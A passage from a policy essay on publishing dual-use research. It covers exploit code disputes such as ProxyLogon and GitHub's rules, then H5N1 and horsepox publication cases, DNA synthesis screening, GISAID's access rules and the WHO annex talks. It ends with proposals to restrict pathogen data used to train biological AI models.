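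The owner of Metasploit could not have brought the same claim, because Metasploit's open licence allows any use. But the fall in pirated copies of Cobalt Strike probably overstates the benefit. Microsoft had reported in 2022 that some attackers were replacing Cobalt Strike with Sliver, a free open-source tool, and Recorded Future had predicted that Sliver would spread.

### The ProxyLogon dispute

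In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed a set of flaws, known as ProxyLogon, in Exchange Server, its email software for organisations. Hackers linked to the Chinese state were already using them to break into servers around the world. Microsoft released patches, and about a week later the researcher Nguyen Jang posted working exploit code that he had derived from them on GitHub. This put GitHub, the largest website that hosts code, in an awkward position because Microsoft owns it.

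According to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021), Microsoft's security team removed the exploit code from GitHub after six hours. But GitHub said it had removed the code itself, under its own rules, because attackers were actively exploiting the flaw. Many researchers suspected that Microsoft was protecting its own product, and they noticed that GitHub had long hosted exploits for other companies' software.

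Nguyen said that the code would push organisations to patch. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* quotes experts on both sides. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, agreed that a working exploit can give organisations the incentive they need to patch. Others replied that small organisations lack the staff to patch quickly. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary suggested that researchers study an exploit privately and publish advice on defending against it. This seems best for the first few weeks after a patch, because it gives defenders most of the benefit without giving attackers a finished tool.

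Removing the code probably achieved little, because copies soon appeared on other websites and GitHub later let Nguyen and others upload it again. Patching servers quickly mattered more. Microsoft reported that by 22 March, organisations had patched or otherwise protected 92% of the Exchange servers exposed to the internet. Many still acted too late, since a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. In April the FBI got a court's permission to delete back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of American servers.

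GitHub then proposed a rule that would have let it remove legitimate research if attackers were using it. Researchers objected that this could cover almost any security tool, including Metasploit. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* sets out the final version, in which GitHub expressly permits dual-use code and assumes that the people who write it mean well. The policy bans using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or lost data. The company may intervene in an ongoing attack that uses GitHub itself to deliver malware or exploits, and users can appeal. GitHub says it treats removal as a last resort and prefers requiring a login to view the code.

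On a plain reading, this rule might not have covered Nguyen's code, because although attackers could copy it and run it elsewhere, nobody suggested that they were using GitHub to deliver it to victims. GitHub therefore came out of the dispute with a clearer but narrower power than the one it had used in March.

### More flaws than people can fix

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

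Although the share is steady, attackers are exploiting roughly twice as many flaws as before, because 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400 flaws and the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. They may also exploit some of the newer flaws later.

Large companies have kept up better than volunteers. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year. Microsoft has paid engineers and can send patches directly to most of its customers. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) cites a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers,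 a repair rate of about 4%. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, but the gap is too large for these reasons to explain all of it.

Disclosure deadlines work on a company that could fix a flaw but would rather not. They don't suit a maintainer with a full-time job and forty new reports as well, because that person needs help checking the reports and writing patches. Publishing the flaws after 90 days would mostly help attackers. AI models can write patches, but someone still has to check that a patch doesn't break the program for everyone who depends on it.

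Fast patching has done more than any other defence to make it tolerable to disclose flaws openly, and it is now under the most strain. Detection rules are the next most valuable defence, because they protect people who have not yet patched and work against tools that nobody can withdraw once they are released. Most of the evidence that these rules work comes from companies that sell detection, though the Lazarus case is a concrete success.

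Sites that host published code have contributed less, since removed files soon turn up elsewhere. Companies that rent out servers have more power over attackers, who need a working machine throughout an attack. Recorded Future found that a third of the control servers it observed were in the United States, many of them with reputable providers such as Amazon. Those providers can switch off a server when someone reports it, whether the attacker is using a free, stolen or custom tool.

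## How biology has handled publishing dangerous research

Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks. Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer, because someone has to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. Biologists cannot count on a quick fix after publication, so they have tried harder than programmers to catch dangerous work beforehand.

### Who can object, and when

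A research project passes several points at which somebody can object before the results reach the public.

| Stage | Who can object | What force the objection has |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The agency or foundation that would pay | It can refuse the money, but the researcher may find another funder |
| Experiment | The university's safety committee, and regulators if the pathogen is on an official list | They can stop the work |
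| Manuscript | The journal's editors, or government advisers whom they consult | Editors can reject the paper, while advisers can only recommend |
| Preprint (a paper that authors post online before peer review) | The website's screeners, usually within days | They can decline to post it, but the authors can post it elsewhere |

The US government has few ways to stop a paper outright, so officials usually rely on requests. The government can classify research it funds, but a 1985 presidential directive normally leaves that research unrestricted if it is basic and unclassified. Ordering someone not to publish privately funded work would raise the same problem of prior restraint as Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code.

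Journals tend to consider the risks late. A funder can change or cancel an experiment, but by the time an editor reads the manuscript, an altered virus may already be in a freezer and the researchers may have described it at a conference.

### The H5N1 papers

By 2011 the bird flu strain H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. That year two teams made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US government had helped pay for both projects, and both had passed a review of their protocols, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

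Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of scientists and security experts that advises the US government on research that people could misuse. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority to block the papers or demand changes.

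In December the board voted unanimously against full publication. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the members thought the benefits for vaccines and bird monitoring did not justify the risk that someone would use the papers to make a weapon. They wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Approved researchers would still get everything. The US health department agreed and passed the request on. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* finds no earlier case of anyone withholding the results of an approved, publicly funded project after the authors had submitted them.

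In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause eventually lasted a year. Meanwhile, the plan to share the details selectively faced practical and legal problems. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists qualified, including in the countries where H5N1 was killing people. US export rules exempt published research, but sending an unpublished method to chosen foreigners could require a licence. Members of the public might also have obtained the full manuscripts through a freedom of information request.

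Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, and in late March the American board reversed its position. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that redaction had proved unworkable. The board had also seen revised manuscripts, which showed that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than press reports had suggested. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published on 2 May and *Science* in June.

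Supporters of publication argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in birds. Many scientists had already heard or read the results, so redaction would have hindered honest researchers more than a well-funded enemy. Opponents replied that few countries tested birds quickly enough to act on such a warning. They also feared that publication would encourage more laboratories to repeat the work, and that one of them would have an accident.

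The case against redaction was persuasive for these two papers, mainly because so many people already knew what was in them. That doesn't mean anyone should have funded the experiments. The board could not consider that question until the work was finished, when it could at best keep part of the work secret, and no one knew how to do that.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool than the American board. EU law requires a licence to export certain dual-use goods, including some pathogens, and the technology for making them. The government took the view that Fouchier needed a licence to send his manuscript to *Science* in Washington.

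Fouchier objected that the law exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. He applied under protest in April 2012, and the government granted the licence that month. His employer then went to court, arguing that he had never needed one. In 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, reasoning that the work had a practical aim and so was not purely basic research. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the work had required a licence.

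The Haarlem court's reasoning would cover a great deal of medical research, since most scientists who study a disease hope to help prevent or treat it. It would also leave decisions about publication to export officials, who are used to judging whether a shipment might reach a weapons programme but have much less experience of weighing that risk against the value of a scientific paper. However, a licensing office can act before publication and enforce its decision, which the American board could not do.

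### The 1918 flu and horsepox

The advisory board's first big case, in 2005, had gone much more smoothly. Scientists had finished sequencing the genome of the flu virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and a government laboratory had rebuilt the virus. Officials asked the board for an opinion shortly before publication. The board unanimously approved publication, and the authors added a passage on the benefits for public health. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified the paper.

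Supporters of publication hoped to learn why the virus had been so deadly, and pointed out that modern flu drugs and vaccines offered some protection. Critics worried that nobody could withdraw the genome later, and that the tools for turning a sequence into a virus would keep improving, as they have. Reviewers in 2005 could only judge what someone could do with the genome using the tools available at the time.

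The horsepox study had no government review. In 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by University of Alberta researchers who had made the horsepox virus from DNA they ordered from a company. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination wiped out in the 1970s. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine, paid for the work. US policy applied only to research with federal support, so the American board had no role. Two other journals rejected the paper before a *PLOS ONE* committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

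The researchers argued that experts had known for years that this was possible and that governments needed to prepare for it. Critics answered that smallpox vaccines already existed and a successful example would spare others some of the work. The critics had the better argument, because the researchers could have warned governments without publishing their methods. *Democratization of Synthetic Biology*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, took the experiment as a sign that the field urgently needed common safety norms.

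### What review has achieved

Reviewers have held back very little. The clearest example of successful withholding is from 2013, when Californian scientists reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They published their findings without its genetic sequence because they believed that existing antitoxins would not work against it. The sequence became public after tests showed that an existing antitoxin did work. This resembles coordinated disclosure in software. Withholding the sequence worked because only one laboratory had it and everyone knew what would count as a defence.

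*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* examines why scientists flagged so few projects other than the H5N1 research. Perhaps very little research is dangerous enough to withhold. But scientists also have little incentive to report their own work, since doing so invites delay and bad publicity, and many have no training in what to look for. The small number of flagged papers is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show that the system is catching what it should.

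Review has had more effect on the rules for later research than on the papers themselves. The White House issued its first policy on dual-use biology in March 2012, during the H5N1 dispute. Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences set up a joint committee on security-relevant research in 2014, as *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research* records. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some experiments on the viruses that cause flu, SARS and MERS. Some scientists may also have dropped risky ideas before writing a proposal, though nobody can count these cases.

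Even so, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who wrote *H5N1* about the affair, found no consensus on how to oversee such research. No known attack has relied on any of these papers, but biological attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

### Moving review to an earlier stage

James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink argued in *Biosecurity in an Age of Open Science* (2022) that checking manuscripts will become less effective as scientists share more of their work directly. A preprint can reach readers without an editor's approval. Computer code and data sets can add to the risk because they may let others repeat or extend work that a written description would only outline. For the small share of research that is dangerous, Smith and Sandbrink suggested letting only approved people use the code and data.

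Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before starting it. Researchers adopted it to stop people from changing their hypotheses after seeing the results, but it also gives someone a chance to assess the risks while the experiment can still be changed. This is a good idea, although preregistration is much more common in psychology and clinical trials than in virology. A public plan for a dangerous experiment could itself reveal dangerous information, so the safety review would have to happen before the plan goes online.

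US policy has since moved to an earlier stage, restricting which research gets funded. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that gives a pathogen harmful new properties. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set permanent rules, replacing the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It denies federal money to research that could seriously harm society and has any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one.

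A single independent body must review any project that might have one of these outcomes before an agency can fund it. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either group, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Scientists or universities that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences money for up to five years.

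The policy places few demands on journals, suggesting that editors "could consider" giving risky manuscripts more scrutiny than ordinary peer review. However, funded scientists must follow a risk plan that can include warning a publisher before submitting a paper. The government can therefore attach conditions to publication when it awards the grant, without having to confront an editor later.

The new rules would probably have barred federal funding for rebuilding the 1918 virus, but not Tonix's funding of its horsepox work. The ban does not cover private research, although universities with federal life sciences grants must report risky projects that others pay for. According to the policy, stopping all such work would take a new law. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

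Some scientists who want stricter oversight are unhappy with the result. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of tighter rules, thinks this policy's vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general. Also according to the report, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Holding up this work does harm and supports Lipsitch's complaint about the wording.

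The American Society for Microbiology also warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP that the country should instead invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This would reduce accidents but would not stop a reader from misusing the results.

Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Separately, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) opened the draft to comment in August, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

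### Open-source biology

Most of these controls work through an employer, a funder or a journal, but open-source biology can be done without any of the three. Its practitioners borrow their method from free software. They publish designs, standard parts and instructions that anyone may use or improve, including amateurs in community laboratories.

Critics argue that open biology may be inherently hard to govern. Open projects try to make biology easier for people with less training, which also reduces what someone would need to learn to misuse it. The work is spread among many people in many countries, so regulators have no central office to inspect. Because participants value openness for its own sake, they may regard restrictions as a betrayal. If one group agrees to limits, others can use the published material to continue the work without those limits.

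The usual reply is that the community regulates itself. iGEM, the student competition in synthetic biology, requires teams to describe the risks of their projects, and experts review the answers. Teams need advance permission to use organisms and parts that are not on an approved list, and they may not release engineered organisms outside the laboratory. iGEM can disqualify teams that break the rules. NTI similarly favoured a bottom-up safety culture, with common norms that people would accept when joining a citizen science project.

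iGEM shows that enthusiasm for sharing does not prevent people from accepting limits. But iGEM has members, and its students want to compete for medals. In Ostrom's terms it is a commons with boundaries and penalties. Someone who downloads a published design and never enters the competition has no reason to fill in the form, so the critics' argument still holds for strangers.

Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris gave a better reply to the claim about skill in 2014. They argued that standard parts had not made biology easy, because laboratory work depends on practical experience that people rarely write down. The need for this experience has probably protected the public more than any rule about publishing. It may protect them less in future if AI models can supply some of that experience, which is one of the worries behind the recent American rules on synthetic DNA.

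### Checking orders for DNA

A person who has read a genome online still needs the physical DNA, and most laboratories order it from a company. The company can check what the customer has ordered before making it, so the paper and database that contain the genome can stay open.

Companies began to screen orders for synthetic DNA after scientists used it to make poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups wrote screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. The US government published its first guidance on screening in 2010.

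*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes a free screening program called the Common Mechanism, which makes three comparisons.

1. It compares the order with a database of sequences that help regulated pathogens and toxins cause harm.
2. It looks for the closest match in public collections of DNA and proteins, then checks whether that organism is on an official control list.
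3. If the match is to a regulated organism other than a virus, it checks whether the gene has a known harmless function, such as keeping a cell alive. Such genes can pass.

The third comparison matters because dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless ones, and every false alarm takes up an employee's time. If the program flags an order, someone at the company has to find out who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the sequence, as a vaccine laboratory usually does.

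The program's code is open source, and its developers planned to publish the first versions of its databases too. They wanted companies and governments around the world to be able to see that it does not send customers' orders to anyone else. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, worry about revealing too much. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work against biological threats and wants to leave enough uncertainty that criminals cannot easily tell which companies would let an order through. These aims are compatible as long as only the minimum standard is public. Some companies already screen for more than the program does, and they need not publish the details.

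The biggest weakness has been that companies could choose not to screen DNA orders. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol, represent most of the world market and have headquarters in seven countries, including China and the United States. But as of early 2024, Wheeler and colleagues knew of no country that legally required screening. A company that skips screening saves money, and that saving matters more as DNA gets cheaper. Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesizers and make DNA themselves, so a sequence may go unscreened unless the machine checks it.

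### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that addresses several of these weaknesses. Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Earlier guidance recommended screening orders of 200 nucleotides or more. New benchtop machines will be allowed to run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

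A 2024 framework already required federal grant recipients to buy from companies that screened orders, but it relied largely on the companies' own assurances. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Grant recipients who break the rules face penalties like those in the July policy. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

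Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Suppliers that serve both groups may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Someone planning misuse would presumably choose the second kind. The funding condition therefore works best on university scientists, who are easy to find and mostly pose little risk, much as licences with use restrictions work best on companies whose lawyers check the terms carefully.

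*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT nevertheless welcomed the policy because it will make misuse harder. He considers some of its key terms vague and wants companies to screen all their customers. Gronvall pointed out that the rules apply only in the US and do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins for those machines. She added that people can alter DNA without having it made from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work it has to do in a short time.

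Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Bills in both chambers have bipartisan support, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into one that covers every supplier. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to comply, signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening in June 2026, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Responsible manufacturers have a commercial interest in such a law, because it would impose the same costs on competitors who now skip the checks.

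A law of this kind could also reach beyond the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign companies would adopt screening to keep their American customers, without waiting for a treaty. This commercial pressure would have the least effect on suppliers without American customers, which would need rules from their own governments. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are already working on such rules.

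## Sharing biological data with registered users only

Anyone can anonymously download the genome of almost any sequenced organism. Some databases of virus sequences have stricter rules, which their founders wrote to win the trust of countries that supply the data. Biosecurity researchers now want registration for a different reason, to keep people from training AI models that could help design dangerous viruses.

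### The open baseline

In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA, met in Bermuda and agreed to release their data quickly. Under the Bermuda principles, laboratories put each stretch of sequence longer than about 1,000 nucleotides online, preferably within 24 hours, and left it in the public domain. Most biologists at the time kept their data to themselves until they published a paper. The project's leaders wanted to avoid duplicated work and to stop companies from restricting access to the genome with patents.

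Biologists deposit most sequences in three public databases, GenBank in the United States and its counterparts in Europe and Japan, which copy each other's entries. Users can download these entries without an account. An article in Think Global Health lists anonymous downloads among the databases' problems and criticises a "near-total lack of governance".

The Bermuda principles suited large, well-funded laboratories that had agreed on a common goal. They were less useful to a virologist in a poor country who feared that a richer laboratory would analyse the data first.

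### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

For decades, countries had sent flu samples to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, 2017) describes how H5N1 bird flu strained this arrangement. Scientists from poorer countries complained that foreign colleagues presented findings from their samples without crediting them. Companies used samples from Southeast Asian countries to develop vaccines without consulting those countries, many of which then could not afford the vaccines.

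There was a separate dispute over access to the sequences. The main flu database, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, kept its H5 sequences in a password-protected section open to only a small group of scientists. In February 2006 the group offered access to Ilaria Capua, an Italian veterinary scientist whose laboratory had received the first H5N1 sample from Africa, if she shared her findings there. She refused and put the sequence in GenBank.

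Capua's choice gave every scientist access, but it did nothing for countries that wanted credit or a say in how others used their data. In December 2006 Indonesia, which then had the most human cases of H5N1, stopped sharing virus samples, so WHO could no longer fully track how the virus was changing.

### How GISAID won contributors over

GISAID, a virus database that only registered users can access, opened in May 2008. Its founder, Peter Bogner, was a studio executive with no background in flu but plenty of experience licensing television and film. He paid most of the start-up costs and spent much of 18 months negotiating an access agreement with governments, scientists and lawyers.

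Anyone can get an account, scientist or not, after a one-time identity check. In return, users promise:

- to credit the laboratories that supplied the data
- to make their best efforts to collaborate with those laboratories
- not to pass the data to anyone who has not registered
- not to impose restrictions of their own on the data.

Users may develop commercial products such as vaccines. Contributors keep any rights they had in the data, so a sequence in GISAID is not in the public domain. The ban on onward sharing also avoids a weakness in the licences of AI models, because everyone who obtains the data properly has accepted the same contract. GISAID can identify a user who breaks the contract and close their account.

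Indonesia agreed to give its bird flu data to GISAID the month it launched. GISAID's terms addressed its complaints about credit and about strangers using its data without its knowledge. Personal diplomacy probably helped too, since Bogner had persuaded Indonesia's health minister in 2006 to release the sequences from a worrying cluster of cases in Sumatra. But the agreement did not oblige any company to sell Indonesia an affordable vaccine, and governments are still arguing about that.

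GISAID had about 6,500 users in 2016 and grew much larger during the COVID-19 pandemic. By the end of January 2026 it held 17.6 million sequences of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. According to GISAID (2026), the average country shares 90% of its SARS-CoV-2 sequences only through GISAID. Many governments evidently prefer a database with conditions to one without, so registration has made more data available to science than full openness alone would have.

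GISAID has said that knowing its users could also help with biosecurity. The help would be modest, because the check only establishes who users are. Someone with bad intentions who gave their real name would pass it.

### The dispute over data feeds

Nextstrain is a free website that displays family trees of viruses. Health agencies use it to follow new variants. From January 2020, GISAID supplied Trevor Bedford, one of Nextstrain's founders, with a regularly updated file of SARS-CoV-2 sequences. On 1 October 2025, GISAID stopped the updates without notice. It also ended feeds to other projects, including the variant-tracking sites CoV-Spectrum and outbreak.info.

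GISAID told Bedford that its resources were limited and that few people used what he produced from the feed. Between March and September 2025, only 79 people downloaded the regional data packages that Nextstrain prepared and GISAID offered to its users. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, called this figure a "red herring". They said the feed existed to update their public website, which had more than 36,000 visitors over the same period, and that they made the packages only because GISAID's rules stopped them from sharing the data directly. Their emails support them on this point, since the feed began in January 2020 and the packages followed in May.

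GISAID also made a counter-offer to run Nextstrain's software itself and return the finished trees. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints* (2026) quotes a reply in which Bedford welcomed this "generous offer", and says that he never followed up. Bedford and Neher considered the plan unworkable because they change their software continually. They also wanted to keep a clear line between their own analyses and other people's, which is reasonable because their readers rely on their independence.

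GISAID's complaints about the other projects were more serious. It accused an evolutionary biologist of giving login details to people who had not accepted its terms. It said that the developers of one dashboard kept taking data but left the site out of date for long periods, and that another dashboard let anonymous visitors download details of more than 17 million viruses. It wrote to CoV-Spectrum's developer that anyone could reconstruct complete entries from the site. If so, GISAID had good reason to act, because it had promised contributors that only identified people would get their data. According to Bedford and Neher in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, members of the affected projects published a response with Nextstrain.

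GISAID stresses that nobody lost an ordinary account. It regards a feed as a privilege, and told Bedford it was unrealistic to think anyone was entitled to one. This position fits poorly with its claim to treat all users equally. Bedford asked whether and how outside websites could apply for a standard feed, but received no answer. One developer did get an appeal, but it went to GISAID's own Compliance Board.

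GISAID therefore writes the rules, investigates suspected breaches and decides the consequences, and a project that depends on its data has no alternative. Contributors may like this, since GISAID is keeping its promises to them. But the public also has an interest in tracking variants, and nobody in the process represents that interest.

In early 2026 the feed was still off, and Nextstrain's GISAID-based trees had not been updated since 1 October. The team still updates a second set of trees each week from GenBank and its partners, but these databases hold little from the many countries that submit mainly to GISAID. Nobody has measured how much this delays health agencies in noticing a new variant. The damage would be greater in the first weeks of a new pandemic. The article in Think Global Health argues that governments cannot build an international system on an organisation that can cut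 off access on its own, and proposes a database run by WHO with open but traceable access.

### The unfinished WHO annex

WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and sequences of viruses that might cause a pandemic, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is finished.

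The Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex was still unfinished in early December 2026. In May, the World Health Assembly, in which all member states vote, had extended the talks by a year. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds of talks since July 2025 had produced no deal, although Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress after the latest round in November. Negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 assembly as the new target.

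*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals. Under the African countries' plan, each country would keep control of its samples and raw data, and users would take on binding obligations from the start. The European Union would instead connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Both would give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to its sequences, so that people could trace where the data came from. The two sides disagree about whether users must register and whether they may download raw data.

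The European Union and other industrialised countries fear that strict contracts would slow research and push scientists to get viruses elsewhere. Poorer countries remember what happened with H5N1. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a delegate from a developing country who refuses any duty to share while rich countries reject contracts and benefits for the early stages of an outbreak.

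James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks both sides expect too much of controlled access. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that a manufacturer can often get the same virus from another source, and that proving which sequence it used may be impossible. He would attach the obligations to the sale of the finished vaccine, which requires government approval. Like the screening of DNA orders, this would be a later checkpoint. It would work only if regulators in rich countries were willing to impose the obligations on their own manufacturers.

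### Five levels of data

Neither GISAID nor the draft annex deals mainly with misuse. Concern about misuse has grown with biological AI models, which learn patterns from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Such a model can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or propose a new sequence. The worry is that it could also help someone make a virus spread more easily.

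*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data from which a model could learn this. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Level | What an AI model might learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
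| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most of biology | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | People with an accredited identity |
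| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | People with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | People who pass screening in advance |

A tomato's genome belongs in BDL-0, where anyone could still download it anonymously. BDL-4, the top level, would cover sequences of altered viruses together with experimental results showing that the viruses spread more easily than the natural strain. The H5N1 ferret experiments of 2011 produced such data.

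The upper levels mostly concern functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does rather than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs such measurements because the link between a genome and a trait such as how well a virus spreads is too complicated to work out from sequences. They admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models keep improving at this, the most dangerous capabilities could come from data at the lower levels, and the scale would need revision.

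Of the levels, BDL-1 would change ordinary practice most. It covers plain sequences of a huge range of viruses, including many that are harmless to people, and the terms for new entries would be closer to GISAID's than to GenBank's. The proposal applies only to newly created data, so older entries could stay where they are.

### Sending code to the data

For BDL-3 and BDL-4 data, Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to work in trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems that hold the data and do not let users take copies away. A scientist sends in a program, the system runs it on the data, and staff or software check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, for example, lets researchers study English health records this way.

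A trusted research environment gives its operator much more control than registration alone. GISAID has to trust users not to pass on files they download, but users of a trusted research environment never receive the files. The operator can also see which analyses people run and stop a suspicious one.

The checks become harder when the result is an AI model. An average over thousands of patients reveals little about any one of them, but a model's weights may contain parts of the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar scientists from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, so other scientists could not download those models and build on them. Existing environments have also mostly handled health statistics, not large training runs, which need far more computing power. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared system so that small laboratories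 are not excluded.

Controls on data might let developers release other models more freely. Publishing the weights of a general biology model carries less risk if the functional data needed to make it dangerous is hard to get.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to make these decisions. Its rules would bind all scientists, including those without federal funding. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The GISAID dispute shows why these details matter. NIH already controls access to human genetic data to protect privacy, and its committees can take months over a request, with little or no chance of appeal.

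### What leaving out viruses achieved

Some developers have already left viral data out of their models' training data, as language model developers do with some hazardous text. The developers of the protein model ESM3 removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of its open version. This made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but barely worse for other proteins.

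The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, trained Evo 2, a model of DNA, without the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells. It published the weights, code and training data, according to its *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. Evo 2 performs poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. But there is no version trained with the excluded genomes for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from leaving them out.

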